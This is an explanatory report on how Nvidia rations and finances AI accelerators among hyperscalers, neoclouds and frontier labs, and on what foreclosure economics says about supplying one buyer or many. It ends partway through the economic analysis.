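# How Nvidia's allocation of AI chips affects concentration, racing and safety agreements among frontier AI labs

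## What is scarce, who sells it and who wants it?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run the largest artificial intelligence models. These chips are called accelerators because they speed up the parallel arithmetic of AI. For several years, buyers have wanted more of them at Nvidia's prices than it could deliver. Some rule other than price then has to divide the supply, which economists call rationing. Nvidia's allocation, meaning its decision about which buyer gets how many chips and when, therefore affects who can build advanced AI.

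The final buyers include the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. The number of labs with enough chips to compete may affect safety as well as business. Racing means that labs put more into speed and less into safety because they fear that a rival will build more capable models first. Safety coordination means agreements or common rules under which labs jointly limit, test or slow development.

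### From a design to a running server

An accelerator carries out thousands of multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a program a few steps at a time. Accelerators suit neural networks because training and running a model consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), a kind of chip the company first sold for video games.

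Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon wafers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms make the substrate underneath, test the result and supply the optical parts that carry data between machines. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, assemble the packages into racks. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one machine. The rack also needs a site, a grid connection and a building, which the industry calls "land, power and shell".

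A shortage at any one of these steps limits the output of the whole chain, and people in the industry disagree about which step is the main bottleneck. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, named logic chips, memory and power. Patel expected power to be manageable in the United States and thought that lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML would be the tightest constraint by 2030. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, gives more weight to buildings. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Huang told analysts that customers often have to secure land, power and building shells two or three years ahead. Memory was causing the most trouble at that point. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that memory prices had risen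 more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027, largely because of the AI build-out.

Nvidia has responded by booking its suppliers' capacity years in advance. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, it reported supply commitments of $279 billion, up from $119 billion three months before, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities. About $267 billion of that falls before the end of January 2029. The contracts let suppliers buy materials to Nvidia's specification before it places a firm order, and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them until then. By the end of October the total had reached $390 billion, according to a summary of the next results, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The goods Nvidia sold in that quarter cost it about $29 billion to supply, so the commitments would cover more than three years at that rate, though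 much less at the growth it plans. In October Nvidia also struck deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optics. The extra capacity would arrive in 2027 and 2028, according to Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026).

Reservations on this scale keep Nvidia supplied but leave less capacity for its main rivals in accelerators, which also depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Those rivals have to find capacity elsewhere or wait. According to Patel, Nvidia secured its TSMC allocation early, and Google is short of capacity. Nvidia thus rations chips to its customers while its own suppliers ration what it can buy.

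### The buyers, and how chips reach a lab

The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle). Kress expected the top five's capital spending on chips, buildings and power to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Governments also want chips, for what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, and mostly get them through regional neoclouds. Companies in finance, manufacturing and medicine make up much of the rest.

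In May, Nvidia began sorting its data-centre customers into two groups. The first, Hyperscale, consists of the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies (NVIDIA, 2026). The second consists of AI clouds, industry and enterprise.

| Billions of dollars | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
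| Data-centre revenue | 75.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 |
| of which Hyperscale | 43.1 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| of which AI clouds, industry and enterprise | 32.2 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| Supply commitments at end of quarter | 119 | 279 | 390 |

The second group's share of data-centre revenue has stayed between 43 and 45 percent. Kress said hyperscalers were renting neocloud capacity to supplement their own, so this share overstates the smaller buyers' independence. The boundary between the groups is also a matter of judgement. During the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company from the second group to the first because its business model had changed.

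Frontier labs rarely appear by name in these figures, though Nvidia lists "AI model makers" among its direct customers, and SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, operates very large data centres of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Patel called them the cloud companies' biggest customers and estimated that each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts early in 2026, with 5 or 6 expected by the end of the year. Patel put the rent at about $10 billion per gigawatt per year. Under some arrangements Anthropic pays no rent. Instead, Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs Anthropic's models on its own machines, sells access to its customers and shares the revenue with the lab.

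For most labs, allocation happens twice, first when Nvidia supplies a cloud company and again when the cloud company picks its tenants. Patel says providers turned OpenAI away for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then came back once it had raised the money. Most of OpenAI's computing power is on five-year contracts, and CoreWeave has leased out more than 98 percent of its capacity for terms of over three years, so a late bidder has to compete for the minority of chips whose leases are running out. Anthropic had been cautious about signing contracts, and Patel thought it would have to accept worse terms from providers it would have passed over earlier. A lab's access to chips therefore depends on its own bets and credit as well as on Nvidia's decisions, although Nvidia's investments in labs and its guarantees for their leases have begun to blur the line between the two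 stages.

### How dominant Nvidia is

Nvidia is the largest seller of accelerators, but its share depends on whether one measures revenue or units, and whether one includes chips that companies make for themselves. Its share of revenue exceeds its share of units because its chips cost more than most others. Google and Amazon make chips for their own data centres and record no sale when they install them. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the company was gaining share, but she gave no figure.

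Nvidia's gross margin is firmer evidence that its customers cannot easily switch suppliers. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8 percent. This means that every $100 of sales cost it about $25 to supply. Higher memory prices should push the margin down to 71 or 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027. After that, Nvidia plans to raise its own prices and expects the margin to settle at 72 to 73 percent. If customers could easily switch, Nvidia would have trouble holding margins like these through a sharp rise in costs.

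Nvidia also depends on a small number of customers. Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the six months to July 2026. In the July quarter alone, only one customer, at 16 percent, was large enough for Nvidia to report separately, while a year earlier two had together made up 39 percent. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia itself, which may be a server maker or a distributor, so these figures shouldn't be read as the shares of particular hyperscalers. Companies with headquarters in Taiwan provided 28 percent of revenue in the July quarter, and most of them presumably passed the chips on. Nvidia's dependence on the labs is also growing, as Kress expected those it supports with its own balance sheet to bring in about a quarter of its business in the following year.

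The leading labs use substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, trains its Gemini models on it and rents it to others. Amazon offers Trainium. AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to anyone. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. OpenAI relies more heavily on Nvidia, with existing and planned commitments of about 12 gigawatts, but that same month it agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and it has since designed its own chip, Jalapeño. When an analyst asked in August why Nvidia was financing labs that were building competing products, Huang answered that many custom chips serve only inference (running a finished model) in a single cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's systems handle every stage of the work and are available in every cloud.

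Huang has an obvious interest in that answer, but Amazon's behaviour lends it some support. Amazon sells its own chip, Trainium, and is still installing another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and the summer of 2028. The alternatives also matter much more to hyperscalers and large labs, which can design a chip or credibly threaten to. A regional neocloud or a hospital group can do neither, and wants a complete system that works with CUDA, the Nvidia software that programmers have been writing AI code with for well over a decade. Nvidia therefore faces the most competition in the half of its market where customers are already the most powerful.

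### Is the shortage easing?

Nvidia expects the shortage to last. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028), but that supply would hold growth to about 70 percent and remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that the company raised its forecast for the year in November.

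Within two weeks, however, sellers in the rental market had more computing power than they could find customers for, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to details relayed by the Chinese newswire 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers also described start-ups quietly trying to sublet servers.

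SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and smaller tenants, was early to cut its prices. It lowered the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, from about $15 per GPU per hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the new rate is about what Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the cut removed a premium that small renters had been paying. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX has put back on the market at about $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53.

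These are large movements, but from a very high starting point. In early 2026 Patel thought it remarkable that labs were paying up to $2.40 an hour for the H100, the H200's close predecessor, when an H100 cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. The comparison is rough because the chips and contract lengths differ, but a discounted price of $5 an hour for an H200 does not suggest that computing power has become cheap. Rents for the Blackwell B200 were still 48 percent higher than in late August.

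How long the fall lasts depends on its causes. One is a new American export rule that stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia. This sends some of that supply back to the United States, a one-time shift that the market can absorb. Costlier finance and delays in building data centres are worse for Nvidia, because a customer without a loan or a finished building cannot take delivery of chips, however much computing its users want. Supply is also still growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips from all makers would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information has also reported talks about installing OpenAI's Jalapeño chips in a data centre owned by the developer SB Energy.

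Nvidia's forecast is compatible with the fall in rents, because Nvidia is taking orders for chips that will start work in 2027, while rents depend on how many chips are idle today. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut for small clusters but said that prices for large ones, on which labs train their biggest models, were still rising. This suggests that the shortage has eased first for start-ups and other small tenants, while a frontier lab that needs a hundred thousand new GPUs in one place still has to wait.

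## How does Nvidia decide who gets chips and financing?

Nvidia's stated rule for dividing scarce chips is a queue. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, described the rule in April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Huang resigned in November, as Nvidia announced, and Colette Kress is running the company in the interim, so his account may not hold under his successor.

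### The queue that Huang described

A customer first works out a forecast with Nvidia, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips. A customer joins the queue only by placing a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders first in, first out. The one exception Huang gave is that Nvidia may serve someone else first, to keep its own output moving, if a customer's building isn't finished or the customer lacks some other component.

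Customers can't get chips sooner by offering Nvidia more money. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. It quotes a price, and customers decide whether to buy. Huang said that other chip companies charge more when demand rises, but that he would rather have customers who can rely on a quotation. This promise covers only quotations already given, so Nvidia can still raise its prices for later orders, as it will early in 2027.

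Huang had been vaguer two years earlier, when he told analysts on Nvidia's February 2024 earnings call that the company did its best to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that were not ready. "Fairly" could mean first come, first served, or the same percentage for everybody, or enough for each customer to stay in business. In the 2026 version, he commits Nvidia to first come, first served, which someone with the right records could check. Both statements are first-hand, but Nvidia has good reason to claim to follow a mechanical rule, since a dominant company that admits to favouring some customers invites questions from competition authorities.

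### Accounts of deliberate spreading

Many people in the industry believe that Nvidia deliberately steers chips to smaller clouds. Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that Nvidia was known for this, and named CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda as companies that got chips so that they would exist. Huang said the premise was wrong. Patel cited no evidence beyond Nvidia's reputation, and Crusoe sponsored the podcast episode.

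Dylan Patel says Huang is bankrolling neoclouds "to engineer a multipolar world", according to the summary of another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. That presumably means a world with many cloud companies instead of a few powerful ones. SemiAnalysis follows the supply chain closely, and Patel may well know more about Nvidia's shipments than any other outsider, but shipments don't reveal why Nvidia made them, so the motive is an inference. Both Sequoia and SemiAnalysis also have a stake in the industry. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark on more than $50 million of hardware donated by contributors including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius.

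The closest thing to inside testimony comes from server makers. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reported that Huang had always closely watched how Nvidia divided chips among its cloud customers, and that a possible glut in 2027 would make this more important. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a French summary written by software agents, attributes the account to executives at server makers and says the aim is to keep clouds loyal to Nvidia when they might turn to AMD or Google's TPUs. Server makers also compete for Nvidia's chips, so executives who received fewer than they wanted may be quick to suspect favouritism. Still, Huang's close attention suggests that Nvidia doesn't simply fill orders in the sequence they arrive, which shouldn't require much involvement from the chief executive.

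Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that they had a wonderful dinner, that nobody begged, and that the two men "just had to place an order". Ellison was telling a funny story to investors who would have liked to hear how badly Oracle wanted chips, and neither account is safe to rely on.

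The most visible evidence is CoreWeave's early access to new chips. CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner, and Nvidia invested $100 million in it in 2023. In the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, CoreWeave said it was among the first clouds to offer Nvidia's H100 and H200 at scale, and the first to make the GB200 NVL72 rack generally available. This early access has continued with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which, according to secwatch.observer, were shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius by mid-November 2026. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested, while Amazon is not on the list despite its large order. Nebius was also due to receive the first Groq 3 LPX racks, a new Nvidia system for very fast inference.

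Nvidia could deliver to some customers earlier than others and still be running a fair queue. A company that does little except install Nvidia's systems may be ready for them sooner than a hyperscaler that has to fit them into data centres and networks it designed itself. Nvidia does not publish the order dates that would show whether CoreWeave overtook other customers.

By another account, Nvidia was looking for buyers. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that even major cloud companies were finding Nvidia's hardware unaffordable, just as an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was about to reach Nvidia. Huang reportedly responded by expanding the financing of smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers so that they would take the extra chips. This is hard to reconcile with Kress's statement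 in August that customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply, unless the worry was about chips due in later years. That is possible, given how far ahead Nvidia had ordered. Tangermann also mentions speculation that Nvidia created an artificial scarcity to keep prices up, but Nvidia is unlikely to have ordered so much from its suppliers if it wanted to hold back output.

### Where a queue leaves room for choice

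Even if Nvidia follows Huang's rule exactly, it has to make decisions the rule doesn't cover, such as how much of each order to fill. In August, Nvidia forecast 70 percent growth when customers wanted 100 percent, which meant delivering about $170 of every $200 of chips they asked for, or 85 percent. Under a strict queue, the earliest 85 percent of orders would arrive in full and the rest would wait. Nvidia could instead cut every order by 15 percent, which would keep all its customers supplied and help those who ordered last.

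Huang's remarks suggest that Nvidia partly divides scarce supply among its customers instead of filling orders strictly in turn. In October 2026 he said that customers were getting far less than they wanted, and that he disclosed the supply position so that none of them would suspect Nvidia of giving them less than they were due, according to 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋：所有客户抢着买英伟达芯片，我却不断让他们失望*. Customers in a strict queue would complain more about late deliveries than small ones. The evidence is weak, though, because a very large order that arrives over several quarters looks small in any one of them.

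Order dates are also a limited way to rank customers. When Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026, it already had purchase orders from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker, Kress said on Nvidia's call that month. If the big buyers all order a new product before it ships, many of them probably order at about the same time, and Nvidia needs some other way to rank them. Forecasts also matter, because Nvidia books parts years in advance and has to decide whose predictions to believe long before the purchase orders come in.

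Readiness is also a matter of judgement, since a site may have power but no cooling, or only half its buildings finished. Nvidia has a sound reason to pass over an unready customer, because racks in storage earn no money, but the customer cannot check whether the company supplied ahead of it was any readier. Nvidia can also help customers become ready. It gives neoclouds reference designs that it says let them bring capacity online faster.

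Nvidia also varies its payment terms. In the July quarter it gave some customers with investment-grade credit longer to pay for large purchases. Its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies. Nvidia's help therefore goes to financially strong customers as well as small clouds.

Because Nvidia has so much discretion, it matters who exercises it. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang on 8 November 2026 after he admitted to an affair with a senior executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. The relationship is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Megaspeed got chips out of turn. An outsider could rule that out only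 by looking at Nvidia's order book.

### How Nvidia lost Anthropic's early business

A chip order for a large data centre costs billions of dollars. Most young companies cannot place one without financial help, so a fair queue alone is of little use to them. Huang says he learned this from losing Anthropic.

In its early years Anthropic needed more money than venture capital firms would give it. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel he hadn't understood at the time that no such firm would have put $5 billion or $10 billion into an AI lab. Google and Amazon made large investments, and in return Anthropic used their computing power. Amazon's first deal, announced in September 2023, was worth up to $4 billion. It made Amazon the lab's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips. Huang called the episode his mistake and said he would not repeat it.

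He also said that Nvidia had not been in a position to invest so much. That is fair for early 2023, when the company held about $13 billion in cash and securities, but less convincing a year later, when it held about $26 billion. By then Nvidia had also begun investing far smaller sums in AI companies, including CoreWeave and the labs Cohere and Inflection.

The loss mattered a great deal if Huang is right about its effects. He claimed that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium, which ignores Google's own use of TPUs. But if the claim is even roughly true of outside customers, two cloud companies created most of the market for rival accelerators by investing in a single lab. Huang's account also implies that an investor can influence which chips a lab uses. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and announced that the lab would run on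 Nvidia infrastructure for the first time.

### Stakes in the labs

Companies can announce much larger sums in these deals than they pay. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. By April 2026 the reported investment was up to $30 billion, and Huang spoke of a similar amount.

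Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, but she gave no breakdown. If Nvidia had by then paid the reported $30 billion to OpenAI and $10 billion to Anthropic in full, a little under $10 billion went to other labs or to later rounds. Those other labs include xAI, the French lab Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. Hudson Labs lists $99 billion for all of Nvidia's private shareholdings in mid-2026, but that total covers many companies besides frontier labs and probably includes gains in the value of earlier stakes.

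Besides shares, labs need sites, and Kress said that they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia has therefore secured land, power and buildings for OpenAI at a campus in Ohio with the developer SB Energy. The first 4.25 gigawatts could support about 1.5 million GPUs of each generation, and the campus will host only Nvidia's computing systems. Having somewhere to put its chips moves OpenAI closer to being ready under Huang's rule. Nvidia has also promised another frontier lab, which Kress did not name, credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts.

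Nvidia wants outside investors to supply most of the money from now on. In August it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The partners had not yet signed definitive agreements, so this figure too is only an announced sum.

### Backstops for neoclouds

CoreWeave got Nvidia's first large backstop, a promise to buy any cloud capacity that a customer cannot sell. The contract, which CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, had an initial value of $6.3 billion, and Nvidia's obligation lasts until April 2032. Nvidia later invested another $2 billion in the company.

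In August 2026 Kress described a more general version, in which Nvidia commits to pay for part of a data centre's capacity. This guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue, and in exchange Nvidia takes a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum. The terms of individual deals are private, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Nvidia guarantees $400 million a year for a site that could bring in $1 billion a year in rent. If tenants pay $900 million, Nvidia owes nothing and, with a 10 percent share, receives $50 million of the $500 million above the minimum. If tenants pay only $250 million, Nvidia pays the missing $150 million.

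The guarantee also affects who rents the chips. Lenders typically want a neocloud to lease an entire site to one customer on a long contract, which few customers besides hyperscalers and large labs could sign. With Nvidia's guaranteed minimum, the neocloud can borrow and still rent to many smaller tenants. Nvidia therefore influences the neocloud's choice of tenants without dealing with them. Kress stressed that Nvidia makes no loans and that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits. A bank can still refuse a neocloud that Nvidia wants to back, but the guarantee is meant to make that less likely.

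### What the $530 billion consists of

Headlines have combined these promises with a much larger set of obligations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* called the whole sum guarantees, although the article was mostly about purchases from suppliers. Two days later, after Nvidia's November results, Shilov put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia has promised $390 billion of that to its suppliers.

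| Commitment | Amount | Who benefits | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $390 billion, October 2026 | Makers of memory, chips and other parts | As it takes delivery of parts and capacity |
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion, October 2026 | Partners that build or rent data centres | If a partner falls short |
| Cloud agreements | $29 billion, July 2026 | Cloud companies | As it rents computing power |
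| Promised share purchases | $25 billion, July 2026 | Companies in which it invests | When the investments go through |

The $118 billion is a maximum. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, and the obligations take effect gradually as builders complete the projects. The figure for cloud agreements comes from Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*, and the one for share purchases comes from Hudson Labs. Other tallies differ mainly in what they include. Tunguz reached $581 billion in August by adding $101 billion of shares that Nvidia already owned, which are assets rather than commitments.

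Of the two largest items, Nvidia's promises to suppliers affect how many chips it can sell, while its guarantees help determine which customers get them. Up to $105 billion of the $118 billion in guarantees relates to construction for OpenAI.

### Does Nvidia pick winners?

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners, and that when he invests in one AI lab he invests in all of them. He drew this lesson from Nvidia's early days, when about 60 companies were making 3D graphics chips. Nvidia's first architecture was a mistake, and anyone choosing survivors would have expected the company to fail.

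Nvidia's investments partly support his account. It has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete directly, and it invested in Anthropic even though the lab relied heavily on TPUs and Trainium. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* reports a different explanation from the research firm PitchBook, which is that Nvidia does not care which lab wins as long as they all buy its GPUs. Either motive would lead Nvidia to spread its investments.

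But the support is far from equal. OpenAI's reported investment is three times Anthropic's, and OpenAI accounts for almost nine tenths of the guarantees. Some of the difference must reflect what each lab asked for, as Anthropic had other backers. Still, Kress has said that Nvidia will stay selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), so it will not support every company. Nvidia helps to decide which companies get large enough to compete, even though it seems unwilling to choose a single winner among the leading labs.

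Nobody can observe how neoclouds would have fared without Nvidia's support either. Huang said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. He made weaker claims about two others, saying that Nscale would not be where it is today and Nebius would not be what it is. CoreWeave had existed for about six years when Nvidia invested in 2023, so his claim makes sense only for the large AI cloud that it has since become. Nvidia's support may well have been necessary for that growth, but it was not sufficient. Microsoft provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and private lenders supplied billions of dollars in loans secured by its chips. Nebius came out of the break-up of the Russian internet company Yandex with more than $2 billion in cash and would probably have built data centres anyway.

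Dwarkesh Patel asked how Nvidia could avoid favouring neoclouds if some of them owed it their existence. Huang replied that a company must first want to exist and come to Nvidia for help, with a business plan, expertise and passion. Nvidia applies these criteria for choosing whom to support before a company orders chips, so they are compatible with a strict queue.

### What outsiders cannot see

Nvidia doesn't disclose order dates, the share of each order it has filled, individual discounts or the financing requests it has turned down. The sales totals for its two groups of data-centre customers are a poor substitute, because a change in them can have several causes. In August Kress expected neoclouds, industrial companies and other smaller buyers to provide most of the growth in the October quarter. Instead, sales to the Hyperscale group rose by $11.4 billion and sales to the others by $7.2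 billion. Nvidia may have redirected chips to hyperscalers, some neoclouds' buildings may have been late, or the factories may have produced Vera Rubin racks sooner than planned.

An investigator with access to Nvidia's order book could check much more reliably whether the company follows Huang's rule. For each order, they would need the product, quantity, order date, site readiness date and delivery dates. They could then compare every pair of orders for the same product to see whether the later one arrived first, which the rule allows only when the earlier customer was not ready. If customers that Nvidia part-owns or guarantees regularly overtook others whose sites were ready, Nvidia was not following the rule. The same comparison for customers that also buy rival accelerators would test the allegation that Nvidia punishes them.

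The readiness dates would have to come from someone other than Nvidia, such as the utility that connected the power, because Nvidia could otherwise explain away any delay. The share of each order that Nvidia filled within a year would show whether it runs a strict queue or reduces every order. Records of the financing Nvidia granted and refused matter just as much, because a company that never raised the money for a purchase order would not appear in the order book.

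## Would a monopolist earn more by supplying a single buyer?

Nvidia could in principle choose one lab or cloud company, sell it every chip and charge it extra for having no rivals. Economists call this foreclosure: denying a firm an input, or supplying it on worse terms, so that it competes less well. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) traces the American legal doctrine to 1912, when the Supreme Court ruled against a group of railways that owned a key bridge over the Mississippi at St Louis and kept competing railways off it. Courts worried about foreclosure for decades before economists could explain well why it would be profitable.

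### One profit to collect

In the late 1970s the Chicago school of antitrust, led on this question by Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a monopolist usually would not earn more by supplying a single buyer. Suppose one company makes an input, and others turn each unit of it into one unit of a finished product. Consumers will spend only so much on the product, and the supplier can collect all the profit by charging enough for the input. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, quote Posner and Easterbrook as saying that "there is only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production". Shutting out a buyer doesn't create a second profit, and it may reduce the first, since the excluded buyer might have had lower costs or a product that some consumers preferred.

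A small example makes the argument easier to check. Let the price that consumers pay be P = 12 − Q, where Q is the total number of units on sale, and let nobody have any costs. A unit could be a large cluster of chips, and the consumers people who pay for AI services. The most that the whole industry can earn is 36, by selling 6 units at a price of 6. (Selling 5 units at 7, or 7 units at 5, brings in 35.)

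The supplier can earn this 36 by selling all 6 units to one buyer. It can also earn 36 by selling 3 units to each of two buyers and charging each buyer a total of 18, which the buyer recovers from consumers. If the Chicago argument is right, the supplier has no reason to prefer one buyer to two.

### The temptation to sell more

The two-buyer plan works only if the supplier sticks to it. Hart and Tirole showed that the supplier has a reason to abandon it when its contracts are secret.

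Suppose buyer A has agreed to pay 18 for 3 units, and the supplier now negotiates with buyer B. If B gets q units, it earns (12 − 3 − q) × q. B earns the most, 20.25, with 4.5 units, which brings the price down to 4.5. The supplier can charge B almost all of that 20.25, about 2.25 more than it would have got under the plan. A would then lose 4.5, because the 3 units it bought for 18 would bring in only 13.5. But A can foresee this, so it won't agree to pay 18. This is the opportunism problem. After selling to one buyer, a supplier is tempted to sell more to that buyer's rivals, and this temptation lowers what every buyer will pay.

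The supplier has a reason to sell more until neither buyer would pay enough for extra units to make another sale worthwhile. With two buyers, this happens at 4 units each. If A has 4, B can earn at most 16, by also selling 4. The supplier then collects 32 instead of 36. Economists call this the Cournot outcome because it is the same as if the two buyers had made the input themselves and competed by choosing quantities.

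With n buyers, each gets 12/(n + 1) units, the price is 12/(n + 1) as well, and the supplier collects 144n/(n + 1)².

| Buyers | Units each | Total units | Price | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

The supplier's revenue keeps falling towards zero as the number of buyers grows. Consumers benefit because they get more units at a lower price. In this theory, foreclosure therefore lets a monopolist recover power it would otherwise lose, which makes consumers worse off.

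The result depends on what a buyer concludes from an unexpected offer. In the example, B assumes that A's contract is unchanged even when the supplier offers B more than expected, which economists call a passive belief. If B assumed instead that A had received the same new offer, it would pay only 12 − 2q for each of its q units, and the supplier would earn the most, 36 in total, by selling 3 units to each buyer. Rey and Tirole think passive beliefs are more plausible when a supplier produces to order, because the supplier then has no reason to change one buyer's contract when it changes the other's.

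### How exclusivity or a merger restores the profit

An exclusive contract removes the temptation directly. A pays 36 for 6 units and a promise that nobody else will get any.

If the supplier merges with one buyer, it doesn't need to promise not to supply the others. Suppose the supplier owns A, has given it 6 units and considers selling a seventh to B. The price of A's and B's output would fall to 5, so B would pay at most 5 for the unit, while A's revenue would drop from 36 to 30. Even if B paid the full 5, the merged company would lose 1 overall, so it would not sell B the unit.

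Hart and Tirole give several reasons why an exclusive contract may be a poor substitute for a merger. The favored buyer can't easily monitor what the supplier ships to others, a customer outside the market may resell units to the buyer's rival, and courts may refuse to enforce the agreement. Resale would be a serious problem with chips, because a lab that Nvidia shut out could try to rent them from a cloud company.

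A rule requiring equal treatment can also restore the monopoly profit. If the supplier has to offer both buyers the same contract, B knows that A can also buy any extra units offered to B. The supplier then earns the most by selling each buyer 3 units for 18. Rey and Tirole conclude that non-discrimination laws can hurt the consumers they are meant to protect, although they leave aside other benefits the laws may have.

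### Paying by the chip, and buying elsewhere

So far the supplier has charged a lump sum for a whole batch. If it can only set one price per unit, it instead earns more by supplying more buyers. Its best price in the example is 6, however many buyers there are. A single buyer paying 6 a unit would resell only 3 units, at 9 each, so the supplier would collect 18. With two buyers, competition would lower the resale price and they would buy 4 units in total, earning the supplier 24. Five buyers would take 5 units in total, earning it 30.

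Huang describes Nvidia's pricing as a price quote that customers can take or leave, which is closer to this case than to the lump sums. A supplier that charges this way and has plenty of chips wants many buyers. Nvidia's actual contracts probably fall between the two cases, since it also varies payment terms and makes investments and guarantees.

A second source of supply also weakens the case for exclusivity. If the main supplier again charges lump sums, but another company can make the same input at a cost of 3 a unit, each buyer could earn 6.25 by turning to that company. The main supplier therefore has to leave each buyer at least that much. The two buyers still sell 4 units each, but the main supplier collects only 19.5 of the 32.

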